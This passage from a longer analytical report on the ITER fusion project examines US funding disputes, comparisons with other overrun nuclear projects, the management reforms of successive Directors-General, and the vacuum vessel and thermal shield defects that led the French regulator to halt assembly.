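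Ned Sauthoff, who directed the American project office, said the reviewers had made pessimistic assumptions to find the outer limit of the cost. Four of the ten specialists GAO interviewed also considered the range overstated. But in December 2023 the Department of Energy adopted $6.5 billion as the official cost, with completion in the last quarter of 2039, according to its *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

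The reviewers' worst case had become the plan, though partly for reasons they could not have known about, such as the pandemic. The $6.5 billion still includes $1.36 billion of contingency, and Congress had provided only about half of the total by fiscal year 2026, so the final cost could be higher or lower.

### Caps, cuts and Feinstein's attempt to leave

The Obama administration's limit of $225 million a year was meant to protect other research, but it made the American contribution more expensive. Sauthoff estimated that lifting it could save as much as $500 million. A longer project has to pay its staff for more years and buy more materials at later, higher prices. The United States spent less than the limit. According to GAO, ITER received $124 million in fiscal year 2013 and about $200 million in 2014, and the administration asked for $150 million for 2015.

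Much of this money came out of the existing budget for fusion research, so American laboratories got less when ITER's share grew. That share rose from 22% in 2011 to 40% in 2014. Feinstein objected to the effect on other research as well as to the cost. "I just don't know how we continue to do this," she said at a hearing in May 2013 (AIP's FYI, *ITER Program Focus of Senate Appropriations Hearing*, 2013). The next month a Senate subcommittee removed all of ITER's funding from its bill because the department had not provided the project's total cost or duration (Physics Today, *Senate budget proposal removes all funding for ITER*, 2013).

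In June 2014 Feinstein's subcommittee went further and approved a bill ordering the United States to withdraw, with $75 million to pay for contracts it had already signed. In *Senate panel orders US withdrawal from ITER*, Kramer (2014) quotes Lamar Alexander, the subcommittee's senior Republican, as saying withdrawal would save between $3.9 billion and $6.5 billion. The saving was doubtful because a member that left would still owe its whole contribution to construction.

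The House of Representatives wanted to give ITER $225 million. Its appropriators warned that the administration's request for $150 million could delay construction by up to two years. The Senate bill never reached a floor vote, and the final law provided $150 million, of which at least $125 million had to go to American hardware (Kramer, *US will stay in ITER*, 2014). Senate appropriators tried to end the funding again in 2015 (Physics Today, *Senate subcommittee to US government*, 2015) and in 2016.

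American funding for ITER is still uncertain. Congress provided $240 million in fiscal year 2024 and $200 million in 2025, but the Department of Energy requested only $77.5 million for 2026, according to its *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2026 Congressional Justification*. Congress provided $170.7 million instead. The department then requested $77.5 million for 2027, with nothing for cash contributions, while it reconsiders ITER's place in American fusion research.

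A project run by one government also depends on that government's annual budget. ITER depends on seven budgets, so it has more chances of a shortfall, although the members that do pay can keep work going elsewhere.

### A missed payment and a missing part

Suppose a member falls €40 million short in one year. If all members contributed in cash, the Director-General could postpone the least urgent work, or the other six could cover the gap for less than €7 million each. If members contribute in kind, the shortfall delays the parts that member is responsible for. The other governments have no contract with that member's manufacturers, and their own factories may be unable to make those parts.

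The damage then depends on when the machine needs the parts. If one missing part delays the whole project by a year, the running costs alone would come to about €200 million at the 2015 rate, five times the missing money. If nobody needs the part for several years, the shortfall may cost the other members nothing. In-kind supply therefore increases the worst-case damage, but not every shortfall does more damage than a missed cash payment would.

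A member can limit the damage by paying for the urgent parts first. According to Physics Today, the ITER Council let the United States postpone its cash contributions and spend each year's money on critical components. This protected funding for the components, but the ITER Organization had to wait for cash it needed for staff and assembly. Congress had the same priority when it reserved five-sixths of the 2015 money for hardware. If the whole American contribution had been in cash, it might have been easier to cut.

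In August 2013 the United States expected to deliver the last of ITER's central magnet in April 2019. By the end of fiscal year 2025 it had delivered five of the seven modules (six and a spare), and it planned to deliver the other two in 2026, about seven years late. But the buildings and other members' parts were late too, so the effect of American budgets on the machine is hard to measure, and there is no good evidence that they alone determined ITER's date.

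### Two projects without seven governments

The National Ignition Facility in California belongs to one government. Scientists there fire 192 laser beams at a tiny capsule of fusion fuel, mainly to study nuclear weapons without exploding them. GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000) reports that in 1995 the Department of Energy planned to finish the facility in 2002 for about $2.07 billion, including supporting research. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010) gives the completion date as March 2009 and the cost as $3.5 billion.

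Many of the causes resemble ITER's. Officials told GAO they had accepted a budget they knew was too low because they thought Congress would refuse a realistic one. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which built the facility, began construction before essential research was finished, and its managers did not focus on systems engineering. The project manager did not control the separately funded laser research the facility needed. The department's on-site manager reported to a different office from the one paying for the project.

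News of problems was slow to reach senior officials there too. In December 1998 an engineer told the laboratory's laser director that the project was $100 million to $400 million over budget and 12 to 18 months late. The following June, the Secretary of Energy publicly said it was on budget and on schedule. According to GAO, the 2013 assessment of ITER found that senior managers had not let staff openly challenge the 2010 schedule.

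A single government can therefore divide authority and hide delays even without a treaty. This weakens the claim that ITER's intergovernmental form was the main cause of its problems. It also makes the facility a poor example of how a project with undivided authority would have performed.

The laser project recovered better than ITER. In 2000 the Department of Energy set a new schedule for completing it in fiscal year 2008, and missed that date by only about six months. ITER had to abandon both its 2010 and its 2016 schedules. The Secretary of Energy could promise to cover the overrun from the department's existing weapons budget, whereas no official at ITER could move money from one member's budget to another's. But the laser project's recovery was a little weaker than it looks, because the department took some necessary work out of the construction project and left it for later, including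 concrete doors to protect staff from radiation.

The Jules Horowitz Reactor is a closer comparison in some ways, because it is also at Cadarache and needs approval from the same regulator. It will test materials and fuel for nuclear power plants and produce medical isotopes. France's atomic energy commission, which Bigot headed before he moved to ITER, is building it and agreed to pay half the cost. French companies and European research institutes agreed to pay most of the rest, but the commission alone is in charge.

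Builders began preparing the site in March 2007. The commission expected to start the reactor in early 2014 and to spend about €500 million. By 2019 the estimate was €2.5 billion and likely to rise, and the government ordered an audit. A new project organization took over in 2020, and the reactor is now due to start between 2032 and 2034.

| Project | Original plan | Outcome or latest estimate | Delay | Cost compared with the plan |
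|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility | 2002, $2.07 billion | 2009, $3.5 billion | about 7 years | 1.7 times |
| Jules Horowitz Reactor | 2014, €500 million | 2032 to 2034, at least €2.5 billion | 18 to 20 years | at least 5 times |
| ITER | 2016, €5 billion | 2035, no agreed total | about 19 years | unknown |
| American contribution to ITER | 2013, $1.122 billion | late 2039, $6.5 billion | about 26 years | 5.8 times |

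The costs are not adjusted for inflation, which makes the longer projects look worse.

### How much of the delay the comparisons explain

Large projects usually overrun, and nuclear ones overrun more than most. Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent (2014), in *An International Comparative Assessment of Construction Cost Overruns for Electricity Infrastructure*, studied 401 projects and found that the 180 nuclear reactors among them cost on average 117% more than planned. Flyvbjerg and Gardner (2023), in *How Big Things Get Done*, report that only 8.5% of the projects in a database of more than 16,000 met both budget and schedule.

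These figures make it very likely that ITER would have been late and over budget under a single owner, but they are less useful for judging how late. Most of the reactors were power plants of a kind engineers had built before, so they should have been easier to plan than ITER. The American contribution has overrun by about 480%, far more than the average reactor. That could reflect the way the members organized ITER, the novelty of the machine, a low first estimate, or bad luck.

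The two individual projects do not settle the question either. Neither is a large tokamak, and both are well known partly because they went badly. A fair sample would also include projects that a single government finished on time.

A rough comparison with two other late projects suggests that sharing ITER among seven governments could have added nine years to its delay or nothing at all. The National Ignition Facility took about twice as long as planned, counting from 1995. If ITER had overrun its ten-year plan in the same proportion, it would have started around 2026, nine years before the present target of 2035. The Jules Horowitz Reactor is on course to take between 3.6 and 3.9 times as long as planned. An overrun on that scale would put ITER's start between 2042 and 2045, later than its members now expect. The individual disputes over ITER's buildings, cables and design changes are better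 evidence that sharing the project caused delay, although they do not give a total.

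## Whether a stronger Director-General was enough

If weak authority caused part of ITER's delay, a Director-General with more authority should have done better under the same treaty. The members have given two people that authority. Bernard Bigot ran the project from March 2015 until his death in May 2022, and Pietro Barabaschi has run it since October 2022. Bigot got stalled work on the buildings moving again, but the schedule he set in 2016 failed. Barabaschi's schedule has held since 2024, though the clearest improvement has been in assembling the machine, which was always the central organization's job.

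### Bigot's terms

Bigot gave the Council his plan in January 2015, before his formal appointment. The agencies would stay legally independent, but he would put them on an equal footing with the central organization's departments and have full authority over the whole project. The Council agreed, but it could not give him the agencies' money because that came from seven governments. His authority over the agencies still depended on their cooperation, and he created a board and joint teams to secure that cooperation.

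The executive project board, made up of the managers of the central organization and the seven agencies, met at least once a month. Before 2015, a dispute they could not settle might wait for the Council, which normally met twice a year. The board could take up such disputes within weeks, and the people who had to carry out its decisions took part in making them. Fusion for Energy, which had many complaints about the ITER Organization, reported in November 2015 that the board was working well.

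The joint project teams dealt with technical problems. Bigot planned teams of 20 to 50 people, chosen for their skills from the central organization and the agencies, with contractors joining when necessary. The buildings team, which started in July 2015, had 64 members.

Europe's agency did improve. In 2015, the milestones it completed each month averaged 78% of those planned, up from 63% in 2014. Bigot cannot take all the credit, because the agency had also changed its own director in March 2015. The agency also warned that counting milestones gives trivial ones the same weight as important ones.

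The vacuum vessel was a harder test. Bigot wrote in 2015 that having two suppliers, Europe and South Korea, was a risk because they used different manufacturing techniques and tolerances. Changes to one part affected others, and the resulting negotiations had already cost tens of millions of euros. He thought it was too late to reverse the division of the work, so in April the board set up a joint team to anticipate problems in fitting the sectors together. Sectors still arrived with edges outside welding tolerances. Bigot had foreseen this kind of problem and had the authority to put people to work on it, but the members had already committed to a division of the work that he considered unwise.

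### What the reserve fund could buy

Bigot argued that authority was little use without money, and asked for a reserve fund under his control. From his experience of industrial projects, he thought it should equal about 20% of manufacturing costs over the whole of construction. On the €3 billion of manufacturing contracts then under way, that would have been €600 million. By November 2015 the members had approved the fund's rules and the board had begun to allocate money, but it is unclear how close the members came to his figure. Europe pays about 45% of the fund, the same share as for construction.

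Because the fund covers changes that the ITER Organization requests, an agency no longer has to refuse one for lack of money. The fund also gives the ITER Organization a reason to request fewer changes, since each one now uses money it might need later.

But the fund does not help when a manufacturer has difficulties, a parliament cuts an agency's budget or an agency delivers a bad part. The Director-General also cannot spend it alone. The board allocates the money, and the agencies that sit on the board also apply for the money. This protects the members from a Director-General who spends carelessly, but it gives the Director-General less discretion than Bigot had asked for.

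Europe's agency now receives modest sums from the fund. This may be because the fund is too small or its rules are too strict, but it may also be because the ITER Organization now changes fewer designs, as it should this late in construction.

### The 2016 schedule

For most of 2011 to 2014, ITER had achieved only about 60% of the milestones in its 2010 schedule. According to Fusion for Energy, the 2013 assessors concluded that none of the schedules the Council had approved was realistic about what the ITER Organization and the agencies could do. The Council had approved them because it wanted construction to end by a certain date.

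Bigot's staff and the agencies prepared a new schedule together and presented it in November 2015. The Council approved only the milestones for 2016 and 2017 and asked an independent panel to review the rest. According to Clery (2016), in *UPDATED*, the panel concluded in April 2016 that ITER could start up in 2025, but that the members were unlikely to find the additional €4.6 billion this would take. The Council told Bigot to find a way to keep the date within the members' budgets.

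The Council sent the panel's report to the governments but, as with the 2013 assessment, did not publish it. The Council was also under pressure to produce a date. The US energy secretary had to advise Congress by 2 May, four days after the Council's meeting ended, on whether the United States should leave the project (Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Accepts Report of Independent Review Group* (2016)). In June the Council kept the date but, Energy Bulletin reported, asked the members for only €4 billion extra, about €600 million less than the panel had thought necessary.

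The date could be so early partly because first plasma required so little of the machine. Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general for science, later described the aim of the 2016 plan as "any symbolic plasma experiment" as soon as possible.

The new schedule began well. The Council announced in 2017 that the project had met all its approved milestones for that year and the one before, and in December the ITER Organization declared the machine 50% complete. But the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending, warned in 2018 that the project still risked further delays and higher costs (Research Professional News' *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors concerns* (2018)).

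The auditors were right. ITER's annual report for 2023 gave the Council's reasons why the 2016 schedule was "no longer workable": supply problems during the pandemic, late manufacturing of parts that nobody had made before, difficulty assembling them, and defects in the vacuum vessel and the thermal shields. A Director-General with complete control of the agencies could not have prevented the pandemic, and would probably have had some trouble with the new parts, but could have chosen a single manufacturer for the vessel or stopped accepting sectors at the first sign of trouble. The 2016 schedule therefore failed partly for reasons that Bigot's reforms did not address.

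### Who would report bad news

Michel Claessens blames Bigot's management as well. Claessens was ITER's head of communications until 28 March 2015, when Bigot dismissed him, 23 days after becoming Director-General. In *ITER: A Whistleblower Report* (Claessens, 2021), he accuses the ITER Organization of silencing or dismissing employees who spoke honestly about problems. Former colleagues told him that managers manipulated data to make delays look smaller, and that an unofficial team reported directly to Bigot, bypassing the other managers. People had made a similar complaint about Motojima. According to Claessens, Council members were themselves reluctant to send bad news to their governments.

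Claessens had a personal grievance, and most of his witnesses are anonymous, but some of what he reports is easier to check. The administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled in 2018 in favour of ITER's former head of personnel, who had lost her job in a single day. The ruling supports his claim that ITER treated some staff unfairly, but not his claim that managers hid delays. He also quotes an internal rule of December 2021 that let the Director-General change the confidentiality of any document without its author's consent.

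Two specialists in beryllium, the toxic metal that was to line the reactor's inner wall, told Claessens they had resigned because managers were neglecting the danger to workers. In 2024 ITER replaced beryllium with tungsten, and Barabaschi lists toxicity among several reasons. The specialists' concern was therefore reasonable, whether or not their resignations influenced the decision.

In November 2021, when the official date was still December 2025, Claessens wrote that the first experiments would most probably take place in 2031. He expected that the Council, to avoid a crisis, would admit to only one more year of delay. The official date is now 2035, though for a more complete machine than he had in mind, so even his forecast may have been optimistic.

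The strongest sign that ITER was slow to admit delays comes from an audit. At the end of 2023, Europe's agency was still basing its official cost estimate on the 2016 milestones, and the auditors found that this substantially understated the cost. This can happen without anyone suppressing bad news, because until the Council replaces a schedule, the agencies have an official reason to keep using it and each government can put off asking its parliament for more money.

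More authority for the Director-General could have made the problem worse. If Claessens is right, ITER most needed dissent from its headquarters staff, the people over whom Bigot had the most power. The treaty had always given the Director-General control over the ITER Organization's staff, who had no right to French unemployment benefits if they lost their jobs. An agency that disagreed with Bigot could turn to its government, but an engineer at headquarters had little protection.

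### Barabaschi's changes

Barabaschi had run Europe's agency before he took over from Bigot, so he knew the disputes from the agency's side. In January 2022, nine months before he arrived, the French nuclear regulator had halted the reactor's assembly, and some of the largest parts needed repairs. He reorganized the staff, renegotiated major contracts and worked to regain the regulator's trust. IFPiLM's *ITER Council presents updated project baseline* (2024) describes the aims as simpler project management, stricter quality control and better reporting. According to Inspenet's *ITER presented an update proposal at its 34th council meeting*, by June 2024 he was planning a new engineering department and a matrix organization, in which people report to both a specialist department and a project manager.

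Barabaschi does not specify which contract terms changed, so it is hard to judge how much the changes contributed. He describes the assembly work in more detail. While others repaired the parts, engineers rechecked the assembly documents and applied what they had learned from the first attempt. Two large stands let workers prepare two modules at once, and in 2024 ITER ordered a second machine for turning components upright. Workers will now wait until all nine vessel sectors are in position before welding them together.

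Assembling and installing a module took 18 months in 2021, but the first two installed after the repairs took 7.5 and 6.5 months. World Nuclear News reported that workers lowered the first into the reactor pit in April 2025 and the sixth in July 2026, almost six months early. The seventh followed on 25 and 26 November. It weighed nearly 1,400 tonnes with its lifting gear, and the crew lowered it 30 meters between two installed modules with about five centimeters to spare on each side (Luo (2026), in *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展*). ITER has thus been installing a module about every three months. It expects to install the last two by the second quarter of 2027 and puts assembly six months ahead of the 2024 plan, according to Guancha's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026).

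Some of this improvement would have happened under any director. Crews nearly always take longest the first time they do a task, and the halt gave ITER's engineers more than two years to prepare for the second. But somebody had to use that time well and pay for the extra equipment, and the pace has now lasted through seven modules.

The improvement is better evidence about management than about the Director-General's authority over the agencies. The ITER Organization assembles the modules itself, with contractors it pays from its own budget. Once the agencies had delivered the parts, Barabaschi could change the tools, the order of work and the contracts without asking the agencies to spend anything. All the large parts for the machine's core have now reached the site, so the agencies' control over them matters less than it did under Bigot.

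The agencies still have a lot to deliver. For the divertor, for example, Japan and Europe are making the targets that withstand the heat, Europe is also making the bodies that hold them, and Russia is making the domes. A consortium in China will assemble the sections before they go to France. A late or badly made part from any of these suppliers could still delay the others. Barabaschi has no more control over the agencies' budgets than Motojima had.

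### What changed in the 2024 plan

Barabaschi's plan moved the start of operation back by ten years. It also changed how the machine will be built. Workers will finish more of it before they close it, and will test more parts in advance, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*. For instance, they will cool several of the D-shaped magnets to their working temperature in a test facility before installing them, because a leak or an electrical fault would be far harder to repair inside the finished reactor.

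Changing the wall material from beryllium to tungsten required changes to other parts of ITER. Tungsten has a much higher melting point, but the plasma can tolerate only about a thousandth as much tungsten as beryllium. To keep the plasma hot and clean, ITER needs 40 megawatts of microwave heating in the first phase of research, twice the original amount, and new equipment to coat the walls with boron. The tungsten panels also differ in thickness from the beryllium ones. Manufacturers had already finished more than half of the steel blocks that go behind the panels, so the designers are adjusting the panels to fit.

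Barabaschi could propose all this, but he could not assign the work. Thirty-five years after the first design teams started bargaining over tasks, a large change to ITER still required a negotiation with each supplier. Japan and Russia took on orders for the extra gyrotrons, which produce the microwaves, under special agreements with the ITER Organization. Europe's agency offered to supply up to 16 if it could pay that much less in cash, partly because Europe wanted the work to strengthen its own industry.

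### A good score against an easier plan

ITER measures its progress with two ratios. The schedule performance index is the budgeted cost of the work completed divided by the budgeted cost of the work planned for the same period. The cost performance index is the budgeted cost of the completed work divided by its actual cost. If managers plan €100 million of work in a year and contractors complete all of it for €91 million, the schedule index is 1.0 and the cost index is 1.1.

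Barabaschi reports exactly these scores for 2024 and 2025. Bécoulet gives 0.99 and 1.14 for 2024 alone. The Council noted in November 2025 that both indices had been above 1.0 in the two years, according to ITER (2025). They look very good beside the earlier record:

| Period | Work covered | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 to 2014 | Whole project | 2010 baseline | About 60% of milestones |
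| 2014 | Europe's agency | Its own yearly plan | 63% of milestones |
| 2015 | Europe's agency | Its own yearly plan | 78% of milestones |
| 2016 and 2017 | Whole project | Milestones the Council approved | All of them |
| 2024 and 2025 | Whole project | 2024 baseline | Schedule index 1.0, cost index 1.1 |

But an index depends on the plan as much as on the work. If a crew plans to install four modules in a year and installs two, its schedule index is 0.5. If the managers then reduce the plan to two a year, the crew can work at the same speed and score 1.0. Similarly, a generous budget raises the cost index without any change in spending. ITER's managers wrote the 2024 plan after the old one had collapsed, when they had good reason to choose dates they could meet.

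The indices have other limits. An average of 1.0 can combine early work on the modules with late work elsewhere, even if the late work will decide the start date. The cost index presumably covers only what the ITER Organization spends, since the members do not report what their own manufacturers charge. Neither ratio measures quality, and a part can count at full value years before anyone discovers a defect.

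Another reason for caution is that ITER also met every milestone in 2016 and 2017, the first two years of the earlier schedule, and that schedule still failed. A new plan is usually most accurate at the beginning, because planners know the near-term work best.

An easy plan could not have produced all of the recent progress. Barabaschi reports that ITER carried out 30% more work in 2024 than in any earlier year and kept up that rate in 2025. It is also installing modules more than twice as fast as it installed the first one. Realistic dates are also useful in themselves, because an agency that trusts the schedule has less reason to keep its own, as the United States did in 2014.

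It is too early to know whether the 2024 plan will last. The lead of about six months comes from one stage of the work and did not grow between July and November 2026. ITER needs the regulator's permission to weld the sectors together. Workers then have to fit 440 shield blocks, the divertor, 18 kilometers of cable and many other parts inside the vessel. They are not due to close the outer vacuum chamber until 2033. ITER has set aside 18 months after that to test the whole machine, including only six months for unexpected problems.

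### What the members have not yet approved

The members are following the 2024 plan but have not accepted its full cost. In June 2024 the Council allowed the ITER Organization and the agencies to use it as a working plan. In November it endorsed the overall approach and approved a matching budget for 2025, but asked for further efforts to reduce the risks and the cost (ITER, 2024). Barabaschi says the Council has since indicated that it approves the whole schedule and spending until the end of 2028, provided that the governments agree.

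This did not satisfy the EU's auditors. The European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (October 2025) notes that the Council never formally approved the plan. Europe's agency had raised its estimate of its spending on ITER by 19%, from €21.6 billion to €25.8 billion in 2024 prices, mainly because of the new plan. The auditors accepted that ITER had needed a new schedule, but doubted whether the EU and France could keep paying that much under future budgets. They also warned that ITER could lose relevance, because important milestones now fall closer to the end of the project and competition from fusion projects outside the EU is growing. They added that the changes in what Europe has to supply might affect innovation.

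They criticized the agency for leaving these dangers out of its risk register. The agency acknowledged the dangers in its reply and said it was working to include them. It added that the plan also had advantages, because tungsten and a simpler building for handling radioactive parts would make safety easier to demonstrate and reduce some costs (Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*).

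The auditors' legal warning concerns deadlines that no Director-General has the power to extend. Under a French decree of 2012, the reactor must be operating by April 2037 unless France grants more time. Barabaschi plans to start in 2035, so a delay of about two years, much shorter than either of the last two, could make ITER miss the deadline. France, which has spent heavily on the project, would probably agree to an extension. The treaty is a bigger obstacle because the 2024 plan continues until 2059, seven years beyond the longest extension that the Council can grant. To finish the program, the seven governments would probably have to amend the treaty, which they have avoided reopening since 2006.

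## Who answers for a defective part: the vacuum vessel and the thermal shields

Defective parts helped end ITER's 2016 schedule. In November 2022 the ITER Organization announced that the edges of the first vacuum vessel sectors were too far out of shape to weld as planned, and that cooling pipes on the thermal shields had cracked. South Korea had supplied all these parts. It shared the work of making the vessel with Europe but was the only member making the shields, so comparing the two faults gives a rough idea of how dividing a component between suppliers affects its quality.

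### Nine sectors from two countries

When Bigot criticized the division of the vessel in 2015, Europe was due to make seven of the nine sectors and South Korea two. He objected that the makers used different techniques and tolerances, and that each had to build its own mock-ups and prove its own methods. The next year, according to World Nuclear News, South Korea took over two of Europe's sectors, leaving Europe with five and South Korea with four.

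South Korea delivered its first vacuum vessel sector in 2020 and its last in November 2024. Europe had been working on the vessel since about 2010, but its first sector had only just reached the site when South Korea finished (World Nuclear News' *Korea completes delivery of ITER vessel sectors*). Because ITER had a second maker, it received its first sectors about four years before Europe supplied any.

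### Edges out of shape

Each sector starts as four segments, which the manufacturer joins with more than 1.6 kilometers of welds. Steel shrinks and distorts as a weld cools. Noh (2025) explains in *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues* that the manufacturers cut the sectors' edges to shape before welding the segments together, and did not allow for the shrinkage. In places, the edges of the finished sectors were more than 5 millimeters out of position.

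On site, machines have to weld these edges to plates that bridge the gap between neighboring sectors. The machines need a regular edge to follow and enough room to move. The full paper, by Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues, describes edges whose thickness varied too much for the machines' settings, and places where the welding head would have hit the vessel.

After an inspection on 1 February 2022, the French nuclear safety authority, ASN (2022), reported that the first deviations had been known since May 2020. ITER had been slow to analyze the causes and had not yet implemented any preventive measures, although factories in South Korea and Europe had kept making sectors. The inspectors found similar problems with the reactor's fuel pipes. ITER required automatic welding, but the approved procedure was manual. Staff noticed this in July 2021 but did not open a formal report until November,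 and they let the welding continue before anyone had justified the exception. ASN called this handling of defects a failure of safety culture.

ITER's managers thought they could adapt the welding to the parts. Perrier (2022), who headed ITER's safety and quality department, described the deviations as limited in *The next step in ITER licensing* and said they required adjustments to the robotic welding procedure.

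The third sector, number 8, was much worse. It reached the site in April 2022, almost two years after the first warning. That June, ASN (2022) discovered that the independent body that checks the vessel's conformity had not signed the last step of the manufacturing plan, which was supposed to be a mandatory stop. ITER explained afterwards that the body still had open comments, which prevented it from signing but did not prevent shipment, though nobody had written this in the plan.

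In January 2023 ITER's engineers expected to add about 73 kilograms of metal to the edges of sector 6, 100 to sector 7 and 400 to sector 8, according to the ITER Organization's *A clear picture is emerging*. The manufacturer may already have machined sector 8's segments by May 2020, so a faster analysis might not have saved it. But shipping it unrepaired made the repair harder, because it had to lie flat with only one side within reach, and ITER had no tool to turn over a 440-tonne sector (the ITER Organization's *Where are we at?*).

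### Cracks in the cooling pipes

The thermal shields are steel panels with about 23 kilometers of thin helium pipe welded to them. After attaching the pipes, the manufacturer cleaned the panels with hydrochloric acid and plated them with nickel and then silver, which reflects heat. Some chloride from this process stayed in tiny pockets beside the welds, where rinsing could not remove it. Bending and welding had also left the pipes under stress. Together, the chloride and the stress caused stress corrosion cracking, in which a chemical slowly cracks metal under tension. The ITER Organization's *Key components to be repaired* attributes the fault mainly to a weakness in how the pipes were attached, but does not say who designed the attachment.

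Helium tests at the site found three leaks in late 2021. The part where ITER first detected them had been delivered a year and a half earlier. Some cracks went through the pipe wall. Because the cracks grew over time, the pipes could have passed a leak test at the factory and failed later.

In May 2022 a preliminary analysis pointed to stress corrosion as the cause of the cracking, and scans confirmed it in July. All the leaks were in about one kilometer of pipe around the vessel's ports. In September engineers found cracks in other pipes too, though most were less than 0.3 millimeters deep. Barabaschi decided to replace all the pipes anyway, because nobody could reach the shields to repair them once the reactor was finished.

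The repairs exposed another fault, which a factory inspection should have caught. The specification required more than 5 micrometers of silver, but Noh and colleagues report that the coating was only a few micrometers thick. Either nobody measured it before delivery or somebody accepted it anyway. Some panels corroded in humid air at a port on their way to the repair workshop. ITER decided to remove the silver and polish the steel, which reflects heat almost as well as silver.

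### Why the regulator stopped the assembly

French rules require the operator of a nuclear installation to find the cause of each defect, correct it and check that the correction worked. The ITER Organization is ITER's operator, so ASN sent its criticisms to the organization's Director-General, even though the factories were working for other bodies.

Since 2013 ASN had required ITER to get its consent before assembling the reactor. ITER applied in February 2021. In a letter of 25 January 2022, ASN (2022) refused, for these reasons:

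- ITER expected the machine to produce more neutrons than the installation's design allowed for.
- Its radiation maps did not show that workers in neighboring rooms would be safe.
- It had not finished designing the radiation shielding.
- It was unsure how much radioactive material an accident could release.
- Its model of the building left out recent changes in weight and known defects, such as places where the foundation slab had separated from its earthquake bearings.
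- The model also left out some extreme conditions, including the most severe earthquake the building must withstand.
- The first two vessel sectors were out of tolerance, so the planned methods of welding and checking them might not work.

Only the last reason concerned parts that a member had supplied. Most of the others came from ITER's unfinished design. Extra shielding would protect workers but add to the load on the slab, and nobody could check the total load until the design was final. ASN had let ITER pour the slab in 2014 on condition that it make this check before assembly.

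ASN told ITER to review the design thoroughly, preferably with outside experts, and to apply again with a final design and a complete safety case. It also urged ITER not to do anything to the misshapen sectors that would be hard to reverse. ITER's spokesman, Laban Coblentz, later blamed the impasse on "excessive conservatism," according to Scientific American's *World’s Largest Fusion Project Is in Big Trouble, New Documents Reveal*.

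Perrier had hoped to provide the main answers by the middle of 2022. According to ASNR, the authority that replaced ASN, ITER still had not reapplied at the end of 2025. Barabaschi reports that ITER needed to submit two sets of documents. It had submitted the first, which covers radiation protection and the reactor's supports, and planned to submit the second, on the vessel, in 2026. In April 2026 ASNR agreed that pressure-equipment rules need not apply to the vessel, because magnetic forces rather than coolant pressure determine its design (the ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach*).

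The refusal has probably delayed ITER less than its length suggests. ITER needed until 2024 to repair the first parts, and has since been able to place modules in the pit without welding them together. The lack of permission will delay the project only if it lasts until all nine modules are in place, which ITER expects in 2027.

### Whether ITER installed the first module too early

In May 2022, four months after ASN's letter, workers lowered the first complete module into the reactor pit. By March of that year, Claessens, ITER's former head of communications, had accused managers of planning to install misshapen sectors "so as not to miss the milestone," although repairing them in the pit would be very difficult or impossible. He also quoted a dismissed employee who said that people who raised problems were told to move forward and deal with the problems later.

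Claessens was right about the repair. ITER's engineers had planned to correct the edges in the pit to limit the delay. When they studied the plan in detail, they found that they could not reach the edges properly, their tools might hit the thermal shield, and the work would make the pit too dirty.

His explanation of the managers' motives relies on anonymous sources, but ITER did have a schedule to defend. Scientific American obtained documents showing that in June 2022 the Council received an internal estimate of a delay of about 35 months. In early July, ITER's website still listed December 2025 as the start date.

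ITER does not seem to have defied the regulator. ASN had written that assembly could not begin, but Perrier took this to mean that ITER could not weld the first two sectors together, which would be irreversible. ASN's inspectors examined the module's installation in June and were broadly satisfied with what they checked that day. ITER still took a risk by installing the module, since it already knew that three similar shields had leaked.

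The failed gamble probably caused little delay. Workers lifted the module out in July 2023, before ITER signed the contract to repair its vessel sector in August. They also had to take apart the module being built around sector 7, which had never entered the pit.

ITER's slow response between 2020 and 2022 to the misshapen edges was a more serious mistake, because factories kept making sectors in the meantime. Pressure to show progress may explain that delay and the early shipment of sector 8. It does not explain the cracked pipes well, since ITER received them before anyone knew about the cracking.

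### The repairs and who paid for them

The ITER Organization hired the repair companies itself. According to its *With contracts in place, the repair campaign has begun* (2023), INOX India agreed to repair two sets of shields, with an option for five more, and SamHong of South Korea agreed to make two new sets. The Italian firms SIMIC and Ansaldo Nucleare took on the repair of the vessel sectors at the site. Ansaldo was also one of the companies making Europe's sectors.

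To repair a vessel sector, welders added metal where an edge was too low, then technicians cut the whole edge to shape with portable milling machines. The engineers preferred cutting to adding because new welds can shrink and distort the sector again. They also compared each edge with the neighboring sector's edge, since the two had to fit together regardless of what the drawings specified. To repair the shields, INOX removed the pipes, cut away 2 millimeters of the panel where chloride might remain, and attached pipes of more corrosion-resistant steel.

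Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks* (2023) reported that ITER expected the repairs to take two years, but they took three. INOX finished the shields in July 2026, ahead of its own schedule, and the last repaired vessel sector was ready on 2 September, according to the ITER Organization's *A summer of substantial progress* (2026). That sector had come from Europe in May, so ITER was still correcting edges on newly delivered sectors six years after the first warning.

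Europe's last sector arrived from Monfalcone, Italy, in October 2026. The five European sectors had taken more than two million hours of work. Marc Lachaise, the director of Fusion for Energy, said Europe had built on South Korea's lessons.

The first repaired module entered the pit in April 2025, 35 months after the original attempt. That gap does not measure how much the defects delayed the whole project. The estimate the Council saw in June 2022 did not include the repairs, and Coblentz expected much of the repair work to overlap with existing delays.

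ITER's announcements do not give a price for the repairs. The metal needed to repair the first three sectors came to about 0.04% of their weight, and Coblentz said the shields were not expensive by ITER's standards. The delay probably cost more than the repairs. Three years of running costs would come to about €600 million at the 2015 rate, but the repairs would account for all of that only if nothing else had held up the project.

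The ITER Organization signed the contracts, so its budget had to cover them first. Unless it recovered the money from South Korea's agency or the manufacturers, Europe paid about 45% of the bill for these South Korean parts and South Korea about 9%. The announcements mention no such recovery. In 2023 the head of the American project office told Congress that the defective parts had not come from the United States, but as a member the United States shares the ITER Organization's costs.

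Factories in South Korea and Italy repaired some later sectors before delivery, while the agencies were still responsible for them. An agency may therefore save money by shipping a doubtful part and leaving the ITER Organization to deal with it. There is no evidence that South Korea's agency reasoned this way about sector 8. But the ITER Organization also wanted parts on site, so neither side had a strong reason to hold the sector back.

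### What a single supplier would have changed

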